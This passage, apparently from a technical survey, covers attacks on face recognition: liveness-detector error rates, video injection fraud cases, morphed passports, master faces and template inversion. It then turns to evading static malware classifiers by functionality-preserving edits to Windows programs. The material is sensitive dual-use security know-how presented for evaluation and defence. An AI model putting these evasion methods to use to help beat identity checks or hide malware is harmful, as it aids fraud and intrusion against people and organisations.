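The researchers usually control the room as well. Cohen and Sharif ran their tests in a single dark room, with wearers facing the camera. Controlled conditions can also make the attack harder. Borsukiewicz and colleagues photographed each volunteer in good light and within a single day, which makes recognition easy, and they expect the paint to work better in large searches of poorer images. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists 26 studies done in laboratory settings and only four that tested whole systems, such as phones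 and payment apps, in uncontrolled conditions.

Success rates per photograph or frame can also be misleading, because many systems keep taking pictures until they recognise someone. ArcFace misidentified the people with forehead patches in about two thirds of frames, so it presumably got many of the others right. A surveillance system may need to recognise someone in only one frame, so a person avoiding recognition has to fool it for as long as he is in view. An impersonator needs to succeed only once if a door allows repeated attempts.

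## Fake faces shown to the camera or fed into the video stream

An impersonator who can show the camera a picture of the victim doesn't need an optimised pattern. A matcher measures only how similar two faces are, so a good photograph of the right person scores well above its threshold. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which unprotected matchers accepted more than 90% of printed photographs and screen replays. The matchers that were better at recognising real people also seemed more likely to accept pictures of them.

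Facial recognition systems that work without a guard often run another learned classifier before the matcher. This classifier performs *liveness detection*, also called *presentation attack detection*, which means deciding whether the face in front of the camera belongs to a living person.

### What a liveness detector looks for

A *passive* detector judges a picture or short video that the system has already taken, while an *active* one asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Passive detectors look for traces of the medium showing the false face, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the wavy moiré lines in a photograph of a screen. Some learn to estimate depth from a single colour picture, because a print is flat. With special hardware, a system can also measure depth directly, add infrared light or flash coloured light at the user.

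Living faces have a lot in common, but attackers can always invent new kinds of fake. A detector learns only to separate living faces from the fakes in its training set, and it relies on whatever trace does that most easily. If that trace is moiré lines, the detector can miss a silicone mask, which produces none. Ibsen and colleagues report that error rates rise significantly when a test includes kinds of attack absent from training. The 2025 survey *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* still lists unseen and AI-generated fakes as an open problem.

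A face printed on a T-shirt can fool a facial recognition system. In one test, eight people wore 100 shirts printed with computer-generated faces in front of a camera that saw them from head to waist. Three face-detection programs found the printed face in more than 99% of pictures. They usually found the wearer's own face too, unless he covered it with his hands, which a guard would notice. When the attacker knew the reference photograph, as he would if he had the victim's passport, two face-matching programs accepted the printed face about 99% of the time.

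The best of five general detection methods had an equal error rate of about 12.5% on the shirts, which means that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it missed about one shirt in eight and rejected about one real person in eight. Ibsen and colleagues then tried a much simpler check, which locates the face and the body separately and raises an alarm if the face is too far down the body. It made no errors on their pictures, but they chose the threshold on those same pictures, all taken in a bright room against a white wall. They acknowledge that an attacker might get past the check by holding the printed face in front of his own, where a real face would be.

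### Error rates in government tests

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines a *presentation attack* as presenting an object or human characteristic to the capture device in order to interfere with the system's policy. It also defines two error rates. The *attack presentation classification error rate* is the share of fakes that the detector accepts as living people. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* is the share of genuine users that it rejects as fakes. As with a matcher's two error rates, moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other.

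Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, measured both rates for NIST. They tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, which NIST had kept from the developers. The table gives the best result on still pictures for each kind of impersonation attack.

| Attack | Fakes missed when 1% of genuine users are rejected | Genuine users rejected when 1% of fakes are missed |
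|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well, partly to discourage developers from tuning their products to the unnamed ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply for bank accounts online and 100 of them are impostors using attack type 4. At the threshold used for the middle column, the bank would let in 13 impostors and reject 999 genuine customers. To let in only one impostor, it would have to reject nearly 20,000 genuine customers.

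Even these figures are optimistic, because different algorithms lead in different rows and a buyer usually gets only one. Ngan and colleagues found that only a small percentage of the algorithms were notably good at detecting fakes. When they zoomed in so that the edges of the photo or screen and the attacker's hands were out of view, errors rose for every algorithm, so the detectors had evidently been using those clues. Adding up the scores of four of the better algorithms gave lower error rates than the best single algorithm for every kind of impersonation. They also ran the same fakes through a second function, offered by 27 of the algorithms, that is meant to detect people hiding their identity, and it generally did worse. With this function, the best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 fakes when allowed to reject only 1% of genuine users, compared with 13% in the table.

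The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run newer tests on commercial systems. In the first round, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median system missed 2% of attacks using prints and screens, and one missed 88%, though NIST's best algorithms caught these types of attack almost without error.

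Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports 2026 results from a later round. Three of six active systems kept missed attacks within the department's limit, but only one of 12 passive systems did. That passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

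How often detectors reject genuine users also depends on the lighting. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detectors. The vendors had set these to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office light, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% on every phone, but in near darkness only one did. One product rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 in the dark. Overall, the odds of a wrong rejection were about four times higher in low light. The study did not test attacks, but an operator who loosens the threshold to reduce customer complaints will let more fakes through.

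### Coloured light on a printed photograph

An attacker can also search for a fake that a particular detector accepts, which makes the fake an adversarial example. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvColor, an attack that uses a printed portrait under coloured light. To succeed, the fake has to pass a liveness detector, a picture-quality check and a matcher.

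The attacker varies only the colour, which is set by three numbers, so the search needs no gradient. It runs on a computer, using simulated pictures with random changes in brightness, angle and blur, and the detector only has to return "real" or "fake" for each picture. Finding a colour that still works under these changes took about 24,000 queries on average. Making that many queries is practical with a copy of the detector, but hardly with one installed at a door.

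The team then printed the portraits and lit them with a lamp. The detector, a published network called CDCN++, accepted 7% of the prints in ordinary light and 96% in coloured light at the best camera position. The reported success rate against the whole pipeline was 88%. The paper's definition suggests that this counts only pictures that had already passed the first two checks, in which case at most about 84% of all pictures got through. Some colours worked on many different portraits, so an attacker could reuse them without a new search. With the best of these colours, 87% of pictures got through under one arrangement of lamp and camera, but only 42% under another.

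Commercial products did much better. The researchers took 500 photographs under random colours and tried them on two companies' detectors, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2%. One reason is that products may require the picture to include the area around the face, which reveals the edge of the paper. One of the two also often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before they reached its liveness model. The colours were not optimised for these products, so an attacker who optimised them might do better. But the paper gives no acceptance rate for the same prints in ordinary light, so it is unclear whether the colour helped.

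Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people who work in industry. Of these, 78% thought visible attacks more harmful in practice than tiny changes to pixels, and 98% thought them easier to carry out. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. The respondents ranked AdvColor as the greatest threat, but they had read the researchers' own descriptions of the attacks, and the team had recruited them through an online marketplace for paid tasks. The survey is evidence of practitioners' concerns, not a count of incidents. Their reasoning is still plausible for an unattended door or a selfie taken at home, where nobody else is present to notice that a face looks purple.

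### Radio interference with the camera

The image sensor is another target. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) held a copper loop against or within three centimetres of an unmodified Samsung phone and sent a radio signal through the loop. The signal disturbed the timing of the sensor's pixel readout and left coloured vertical lines in the picture. Fitzsimmons and Czajka filmed 50 people's faces displayed on a laptop screen and compared the results using seven face matchers, but did not test liveness detection.

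The paper's headline false non-match rate of 100% applies only to DINOv3, a general vision model that failed on fewer than 1% of comparisons without interference. Two strong face-recognition networks made no errors with or without interference. The rate for three others rose from 5% or 6% to about 8%. The rate for the commercial matcher VeriLook rose from zero to 22%, or 11 of the 50 people.

These numbers are shaky. The researchers set the thresholds for a false match rate of 0.1% using 1,225 comparisons between different people, so each threshold depends on roughly one pair. They also compared frames from the same clip with each other, whereas a working system would compare a disturbed frame with a clean template. At a much looser threshold (a 5% false match rate), they report that 96% of the disturbed faces matched somebody else on one network. But with 49 other people to match, a stranger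 would match at least one by chance about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁹, if the comparisons are independent). Fitzsimmons and Czajka have shown that interference can stop some matchers from recognising a face, but their results give little evidence that it helps anyone impersonate a chosen person.

### Video injection and fraud

In *video injection*, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly into the system. An app normally gets the camera's picture from the phone or computer, but the attacker arranges for it to receive frames from other software, which acts as a virtual camera. Ngan and colleagues note that on personal devices a virtual camera is hard to tell from a real one. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only what someone presents to the capture device, and NIST's test did not include injection.

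Injection removes most of the traces that a passive detector relies on, because there is no paper, screen or mask. If the attacker injects a genuine recording of the victim, the video does show a living face, but not one that is in front of the camera at that moment. If the system requires a movement, the attacker has to synthesise it, either by animating a photograph or by swapping the victim's face onto their own in live video.

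In 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai described a case in which two people bought photographs and personal data and used software to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. The pair passed a government face check using a phone altered to send these clips in place of the camera's picture. They used the identities to issue false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan (about $76 million at the time).

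Hong Kong police reported in 2023 that they had arrested six people over a scheme that used eight lost identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. Police said the group had used deepfakes to get past face recognition at least 20 times. It is unclear from the police figures whether the group fed the images into the video stream or showed them to a camera.

A New Jersey man used his own face to defraud California's unemployment programme during the pandemic. According to US prosecutors, he sent the identity company ID.me forged driving licences that combined stolen names with photographs of himself, sometimes in a wig, and then took matching selfies. Liveness detection cannot stop this, because the face is live and matches the document. Document checks should stop it, but Biometric Update calls the results of the DHS test of those checks "soberingly poor".

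Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone computed an adversarial example. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes. Its warning signs included a customer using a third-party webcam plugin during a live identity check. This suggests injection, which the public tests of liveness detection mostly leave out.

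### Prompts, attested devices and injection tests

Prompts stop a still photograph, and they stop a stolen recording if the attacker cannot predict them. Nods and blinks make poor prompts because there are so few such movements that an attacker can prepare a clip of each, as the Shanghai pair did. A random sequence of coloured flashes from the phone's screen is harder to prepare for, since the right colours have to reflect off the face in the right order. But an attacker who swaps faces in live video can follow the prompts himself, and his own skin reflects the flashes, so the software only has to preserve his movements and the reflected colours. The better results for active systems in the DHS test were against presentation attacks and may not apply to injection attacks.

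*Device attestation* checks the phone instead of the picture. Protected hardware in the phone holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement that the operating system is unmodified and the app is genuine. The service verifies the signature before it trusts the video. This would make an altered phone like the one in Shanghai much harder to use, though an attacker who finds a flaw in the phone's security may still get a valid signature. Attestation offers less protection when a customer uses a laptop browser and an ordinary webcam, and a bank that refuses all these customers will lose business. It also doesn't check what is in front of the lens, so the service still needs liveness detection to catch an attacker who uses an unmodified phone and holds up a screen or wears a mask.

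Standards for injection attacks are newer than those for presentation attacks. A 2024 European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, describes how to test whether a product detects injected images, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on their own version, ISO/IEC 25456. Official requirements for liveness detection already exist. ID Tech Wire's *Data Cards* (2026) describes a guide to NIST's revised identity guidelines, which require face recognition to include presentation attack detection at the upper two of three levels of login security. Tests for injection attacks should make products easier to compare, but a pass covers only the methods the testers tried, and attackers can change their software faster than a standards committee can revise a test.

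## Morphed photographs, master faces and faces rebuilt from templates

A matcher compares a new picture with a stored one, and an attacker can tamper with the stored one. Some passport offices make this easy by letting applicants supply their own photographs.

### One passport for two people

A *morph* is a photograph that blends two or more faces. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack with the example of a wanted criminal who cannot travel under his own name. A friend applies for a passport with a morph of both their faces. If the officer thinks the photograph looks enough like the friend, the office issues a passport that the criminal can travel on under the friend's name. The passport passes checks for forgery because it is genuine.

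The attack works because a matcher accepts any embedding within a certain angle of the template. Suppose, as before, that two photographs of one person score 0.7, strangers score 0 and the threshold is 0.4. Let a and b be the embeddings of the photographs in the morph, scaled to length 1, and suppose the morph's embedding m lies halfway between them:

m = (a + b) / ‖a + b‖

Since a and b are at right angles, m is 45 degrees from each, which is a similarity of about 0.71. At the gate, the camera takes a new picture of the traveller, which scores 0.7 against his photograph in the morph. If the difference between his two pictures has nothing to do with the other person's face, the new picture scores 0.7 × 0.71, or about 0.49, against the morph. Both people therefore pass. A blend of three faces would score 0.404 and just get through, while a blend of four would fail at 0.35. (Recognition networks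 are not linear, so a real morph rarely lands exactly halfway.)

Morphs work better when the contributors look alike. If their photographs score 0.2 against each other, the morph's score at the gate rises to 0.54. Ngan and Grother (2025) say in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance for passport offices and border agencies, that morphs of people of the same sex and similar age and race are also much harder for officials to spot.

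Raising the threshold to 0.5 would stop the two-face morph in the example, but it would also turn away more honest travellers with old or poor photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that leading developers have greatly reduced their missed-match rates over seven years, but their algorithms' vulnerability to morphs has fallen little, if at all. The example suggests why, since a better network that raised the same-person score from 0.7 to 0.8 would also raise the morph's score, from 0.49 to 0.57. The false match rate does not reflect this vulnerability, because operators measure it on strangers and a morph contains part of the traveller's own face.

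### How many morphs are in circulation

Some morphed photographs have appeared in real passports. In 2018, German activists obtained an authentic passport with a picture that blended the faces of a group member and Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) also describes a commercial scheme. Police at Ljubljana airport found more than 40 cases in the 12 months before September 2021, involving Albanian citizens who had applied for Slovenian passports. The sellers offered a travel route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw.

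Counts of discovered morphs differ widely. According to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, about half of 20 surveyed agencies had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five each, which makes about 50 at most in total. Science Norway, a research news site, puts the number discovered across Europe at more than 1,000. The counts may cover different agencies and periods, and they include only morphs that somebody noticed. Ngan and Grother say that the true prevalence is unknown and that the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration work.

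People are poor at noticing morphed photographs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of morphs that blended two faces equally as pictures of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to the observers helped only a little. Professional experience may not help much either. EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* (2026) reports average accuracies of 64.7% for border guards and 72.6% for face comparison experts when they had a second photograph to compare.

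### Detecting a morph with one photograph or two

A passport office processing a new application may have only the suspect photograph. In that case, it can use a single-image detector, which looks for traces of blending such as odd skin texture or faults around the iris and nostrils. These traces vary with the software that made the morph, and retouching the picture or printing and scanning it can remove them.

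Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was an algorithm from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique. By August 2025, NIST reported that the best detectors caught up to 100% of morphs at the same false alarm rate if they had been trained on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall to well below 40%. An attacker can choose the software, so the lower figure is the safer guide for a passport office.

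A border gate also has a live picture of the traveller. A *differential* detector compares it with the passport photograph and looks for signs that they do not show quite the same person. It usually builds on face recognition technology, so it depends less on the traces left by a particular morphing program. NIST reports that in the best cases these detectors catch 72% to 90% of morphs across different kinds of morphing software. In 2026, NIST's Mei Ngan gave the example of a leading algorithm that would catch roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine cases.

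Suppose 10,000 travellers use a set of gates in a day and one of them has a morphed passport. That algorithm would flag about 100 honest travellers and have a 72% chance of flagging the dishonest one. If it did, staff would still have to work out which of the flagged travellers was the fraudster. Ngan suggested running such detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which avoids delaying everyone but may let the fraudster leave the airport.

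If officers can stop the traveller, Ngan and Grother recommend taking a new, high-quality photograph and comparing it with both the passport picture and the first live picture. The two live pictures should match closely. A much weaker match with a recently issued passport suggests a morph, though ageing, surgery or a bad photograph can also lower the score. Some passports also store fingerprints or iris images, which are harder to manipulate because officials often collect them in person.

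*Face demorphing*, a newer approach, tries to reverse the blend by using a live picture of one contributor to reconstruct the other's face from the passport photograph. This could expose the fraud and identify the accomplice. NIST has added a test for this to *FATE MORPH*, its continuing evaluation.

Passport offices can also search their own records at renewal. A morph should match the applicant's earlier photographs less closely than a genuine new photograph would, and the search may also bring up the other person whose face was blended into it. Ngan and Grother consider it more effective to keep morphs out of the system by having trained staff take the photographs and send them directly to the office. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that Germany has installed kiosks in municipal offices for passport applications.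 A kiosk without staff still needs a liveness check, since an applicant could hold up a morph on a tablet.

### Faces that match many people

Unlike a morph, which needs photographs of both people, a *master face* is a single image intended to match many people whom the attacker has never seen. It exploits the fact that real faces are not spread evenly through the embedding space. A false match rate of one in a thousand is an average, and an image in a crowded region can match a much larger share of people.

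Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched for master faces with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. They scored each face by the number of people it matched. Because this score has no useful gradient, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests a batch of faces, keeps the best and generates new candidates near them. A small neural network, trained during the search, predicted which candidates were likely to score well, so they tested far fewer poor ones.

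The researchers used one photograph of each of 5,749 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection. For the single-face tests, they ran the search on 4,038 people and measured success on the other 1,711. They then built sets of nine faces, aiming each new face at people the earlier ones had missed. The table gives the share of people matched.

| Matcher | One face from random search | One face from the new method | Nine faces |
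|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 4.7% | 21.6% | 63.9% |
| FaceNet | 9.9% | 16.6% | 43.8% |
| SphereFace | 6.8% | 17.6% | 44.2% |

The FaceNet threshold gave a false match rate of about one in a thousand, so an average stranger would match about two of the 1,711 people, while the master face matched 284. The nine-face figures are less convincing as a forecast of how the faces would perform on other people, because the researchers measured them on the same people they had used in the search.

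The generated faces tended to look old. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that the older white men in the collection vary less than the younger ones, so one face can cover more of them. Only 22% of the faces in the collection are female, and a different population might produce different master faces and lower coverage.

The team also tried to calculate the best embeddings directly. Together, nine points in Dlib's embedding space were close enough to match 91.6% of the people, but an attacker needs pictures, so the researchers trained a network to turn those points into faces. Dlib's detector recognised only two of the nine results as faces, and none matched more than about 2% of people. A point that matches many people may not correspond to any realistic face.

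### Whether master faces work on other matchers

In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested the published images from Shmelkin's group and another team on six newer recognition models, including ArcFace and MagFace, using three collections with more than 8,000 people in total. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, the images matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, and their comparison scores were much like those between ordinary strangers. This was true even on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which both teams had used to make the images, so a change of population cannot explain the failure.

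Terhörst and colleagues concluded that a master face exploits places where a particular model separates people badly. They also calculated how many people a master face could match if a model separated everyone perfectly. Those people would all have to lie within the threshold distance of the master face but farther than that from one another. If embeddings lay on a circle, only two people could meet both conditions, one on each side of the master face. In higher dimensions a master face could match more people, but the total number the space can hold grows much faster, so the share it could match shrinks. In the paper's example, the greatest possible share falls from 12.5% in two dimensions to 7.5% in three. Real embeddings often have 512 dimensions, but the researchers solved the problem only for up to ten and extrapolated from there, so the downward trend is more reliable than any exact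 figure for 512.

The two papers tested different attacks, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Shmelkin and colleagues optimised their images against the matcher they then attacked, and never claimed that the images would work on others. Terhörst and colleagues tested only images made for other models. An outsider who downloads a published master face should therefore expect little more success than with a random photograph. Somebody who can run thousands of comparisons on a copy of the target matcher has a better chance, but Terhörst and colleagues did not measure how much better. The Tel Aviv group's extension, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), searches directly against more recent models, so moving to a newer matcher may not stop an attacker who can get a copy of it.

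### Rebuilding a face from its template

Shmelkin's image-generating network failed on artificial points but performed well on the embeddings of real faces, which are what an attacker gets when a template database leaks. *DiffMI* (2025) warns that operators often store embeddings unencrypted because they consider them harmless, and that many commercial services return embeddings or similarity scores through their APIs.

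A template does not contain enough information to recover the original photograph exactly. ArcFace typically reduces the 37,632 colour values of its input image to 512 numbers, so many pictures must have nearly the same template. This does not protect the person, because an attacker needs only one picture that scores above the threshold. Training also makes the embedding keep what distinguishes one person from another and discard much of the lighting and pose, which a face generator can replace with anything plausible.

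*LBFTI* (2026) describes the usual attacker, who has a stolen template and can send pictures to the same recognition model and receive their templates. The attacker collects many pairs of pictures and templates and uses them to train a second network, the *inverter*, to turn templates back into faces. A rebuilt face passes the basic test if the model gives it a template close enough to the stolen one to count as a match. LBFTI is also designed to reproduce the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth well enough for a person to recognise the face.

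Face generators have made it easier to rebuild faces from templates. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) traces the methods from NbNet, which inverted FaceNet embeddings in 2018, through those built on StyleGAN in 2023 to Arc2Face in 2024. Arc2Face was trained on millions of faces from the web and generates a person's face directly from an ArcFace embedding, so an attacker with stolen ArcFace templates may not need to train an inverter.

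A rebuilt face does more damage if it also works on other systems, and *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) includes an attacker who uses it on a different system. This is harder than matching the leaked template, because the other system will usually hold a template computed by another network from another photograph. Suppose a rebuilt face scores 0.6 against the leaked template, and that template scores 0.7 against another photograph of the same person. If the two differences are unrelated, the rebuilt face scores only 0.42 against the second photograph, barely above the threshold of 0.4, even on the same network. An inverter may also have learned one network's quirks rather than the person's appearance. A true likeness should carry over much better, because every face matcher is designed to measure likeness. The attacker still has to get the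 picture past a liveness check or inject it behind the camera.

### Protecting templates

A service can store a scrambled form of a password, called a hash, and compare hashes at each login. This does not work for faces because two photographs of one person give slightly different embeddings, and an ordinary hash turns a slight difference into a completely different result. Template protection has to hide the embedding and still allow an approximate comparison. Ideally, an operator could also cancel a stolen template and issue a new one, since the customer cannot change their face.

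*Cancellable* templates use a secret transformation. A simple version applies the same rotation to every embedding, which leaves the angles between them unchanged, so matching works as before. After a leak, the operator chooses a new rotation and the old templates no longer match. But anyone who steals the secret along with the templates can undo the rotation. An attacker who can submit pictures and receive protected templates can also train an inverter on those pairs without knowing the secret. Using a separate secret for each customer makes this much harder, but the operator then has more secrets to guard.

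Another method, *homomorphic encryption*, lets a server compute the similarity of two embeddings without decrypting them. It protects a stolen database if the key is stored elsewhere, but it takes more computing power. It does not protect against an attacker who can see the similarity scores, since some inversion methods need only those. A service with encrypted templates should therefore return only accept or reject and limit the number of attempts.

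## Altered programs that pass static malware classifiers

An altered program must still run, so attacks on static malware classifiers exploit parts of a file that affect the model's score but not what the program does. Windows programs have many such parts.

### What a Windows program file contains

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. Each file begins with a header and a small program left over from DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. Windows needs two values from this area and ignores the rest. Further headers give the type of processor, the size of the code and the address where execution starts. A table lists the name, size and position of each *section*. Sections hold the compiled code, data and resources such as icons. Some files also have an *overlay*, extra bytes after the last section that Windows does not load with the program.

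Most programs also list their *imports*, the functions they use from Windows or other libraries. Detectors rely heavily on this list, because a program that encrypts files needs different functions from a text editor. But Windows looks up every listed function when the program starts, even those the program never calls, so an attacker can add unused imports to change the list without changing the program's behaviour.

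### Trees on chosen features, networks on raw bytes

Some detectors use measurements that experts have chosen. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides such measurements for 1.1 million Windows files, so that researchers can compare detectors without sharing malware or copyrighted software. The measurements cover each file's size, headers, sections, imports and exports (functions it offers to other programs). They also include counts of byte values and of readable text, and a measure of how random the bytes look, which tends to be high in compressed or encrypted data.

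The names of imported functions and libraries also have to be converted to numbers, so a hash function assigns each function to one of 1,024 slots and each library to one of 256. The full vector has 2,381 numbers in the second version of the dataset, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022), so the 1,280 slots for imports make up more than half of it.

Anderson and Roth trained *gradient-boosted trees* on these features. Each tree's yes-or-no questions, such as whether a section's randomness exceeds some value, lead to a number, and the score is the sum over all the trees:

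F(x) = h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₘ(x)

Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The sum of their scores, like the score of a single decision tree, has no useful gradient.

The other family learns directly from bytes. MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, introduced, reads about the first two million bytes of a file. A byte value is a code rather than a quantity (byte 65 is not "more" than byte 64), so the network first replaces each byte with eight learned numbers. It then cuts the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters, each a learned pattern detector, to every window. For each filter j it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file:

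zⱼ = max over windows i of gⱼ(window i)

This reduces a file with 4,000 windows to 128 numbers, from which the last layer computes the score. One new window can raise any of these numbers. It cannot cancel a filter's response to malicious code elsewhere in the file, but it can outweigh that response by triggering filters associated with benign software.

In Anderson and Roth's comparison, the trees beat MalConv even with their default settings. Researchers have since tried larger byte-based networks, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a move towards transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

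### The altered program must still run

The research literature calls evasive Windows programs *adversarial EXEmples*. Of the problem-space constraints, the one that matters most here is that the file must stay valid and keep its malicious payload, as *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) emphasises. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of an altered program as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

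Here φ extracts the features, z is the original program, T is the sequence of edits and x is the original feature vector. δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η represents the side-effect features. Suppose a program scores 1.0, any score below zero counts as benign, and δ would lower the score by 1.4. If the supporting code needed for the edit adds back 0.6, the program ends at 0.2 and the detector still catches it. An attacker therefore has reason to aim well past the threshold.

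Pierazzi and colleagues also prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for such an attack. The attack is possible only if the model classifies some feature vector within the permitted changes as benign. It is guaranteed to be possible if the attacker also knows edits that produce every permitted feature change exactly. This second condition rarely holds for programs, so the attacker may find no working edit even when such a feature vector exists. The first condition helps defenders, because proving that no permitted feature vector evades the model also proves that no altered program can.

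One attack on Android malware detection takes working code from benign apps, along with everything that code needs to run, and adds it to a malicious app. It removes nothing from the malicious app, which protects the malicious function. The attackers had full knowledge of their target, DREBIN, a linear classifier that uses yes-or-no features such as permissions and web addresses. They also evaded a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features.

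Some earlier attacks look weaker by this standard. One added unused permissions to an app's declarations, but a simple clean-up before classification would remove them. More recently, Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, attacked a detector that reads a program's function calls as text. They found the calls that contributed most to a malicious verdict and replaced their names with invented ones. This reliably changed the verdict, but they edited the extracted graph of calls rather than the program itself. An attacker would still need a working program that produces the altered graph.

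### Header space, inserted content and benign material

Three classes of functionality-preserving change recur in attacks on Windows detectors.

The smallest alteration changes only the part of the DOS area that Windows ignores. This hardly affects the EMBER features, which describe the later headers in detail but include the DOS area only in whole-file counts of bytes and text. MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, has no built-in way to treat the DOS area differently from the rest of the file. The area falls within the first window it examines, and a filter can respond as strongly to a pattern there as to one in the code.

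A second class of attack inserts content between the headers and the first section, as in one of the attacks that *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) surveys. The insertion adds new patterns and also moves everything after it. MalConv's windows start every 500 bytes regardless of the file's content, so inserting 4,096 bytes shifts the rest of the file by 96 bytes relative to the windows. The later windows then divide the same program at different points. Appending bytes to the end of the file causes no such shift, and it has no effect if those bytes fall beyond the network's maximum input length.

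The third class adds material from benign programs. GAMMA, which Luca Demetrio and colleagues published in 2021, adds content from harmless software to the malware as extra sections and searches for a combination that lowers the score. The added material contains patterns that MalConv has learned to associate with harmless files. It also changes several EMBER features that are averages or totals over the whole file. If an attacker adds 900 kilobytes of benign data to a 300-kilobyte program, three quarters of the bytes counted come from benign software. The 1,280 import values do not change, however, so trees that split only on imports give the same output as before.

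These attacks do not need the classifier's gradient. *MiniMal* (2025) assumes an attacker who sees only the verdict, "malicious" or "benign". The attack first adds content until the file passes, then removes whatever is unnecessary. It succeeded against three machine-learning detectors in 98.56% to 99.96% of attempts, with average changes of 32% to 39%, roughly a tenth of what earlier methods needed. Smaller changes help a real attacker because upload limits can block a bloated file and heavy edits can stop a program from running. All the altered programs kept their function when the researchers ran them in Cuckoo, an isolated test environment, though this check covers only behaviour that appears during the test.

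### Thirty detectors under the same conditions

Results like these are hard to compare because each team uses its own data, thresholds and attacks. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 detectors on the same files. The team retrieved 749,986 of the programs used to build the EMBER dataset, all from 2017 or earlier, and split them at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. One detector used the EMBER features and trees, five were byte-based networks, and the other 24 were *certifiable* versions of four of those networks, meant to have a mathematical guarantee against small changes.

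Four metrics, each between 0 and 1, make up the overall score:

- Performance at deployment is the *F1 score* on the test files, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R the share of malware caught. For uncertified models, the threshold allows 1% false alarms.
- Performance over time is the average F1 score on programs dated from January 2019 to April 2022, weighted by the number of programs in each four-month period.
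- Robustness is the average detection rate on altered malware as the permitted number of changed bytes grows, up to the largest change in the whole benchmark.
- Speed is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time in seconds to judge one file on an ordinary processor.

For the robustness test, the researchers chose 5,000 programs that a tool found not to be *packed*, meaning compressed or encrypted until they run. They attacked the detectors by rewriting DOS headers, inserting content and using GAMMA. The attacker could see the detector's scores and used a genetic algorithm with ten variants per round and at most 500 queries per attack. The researchers also ran every altered file through all the other detectors to test whether the attacks transferred.

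| Detector | At deployment | Over time | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
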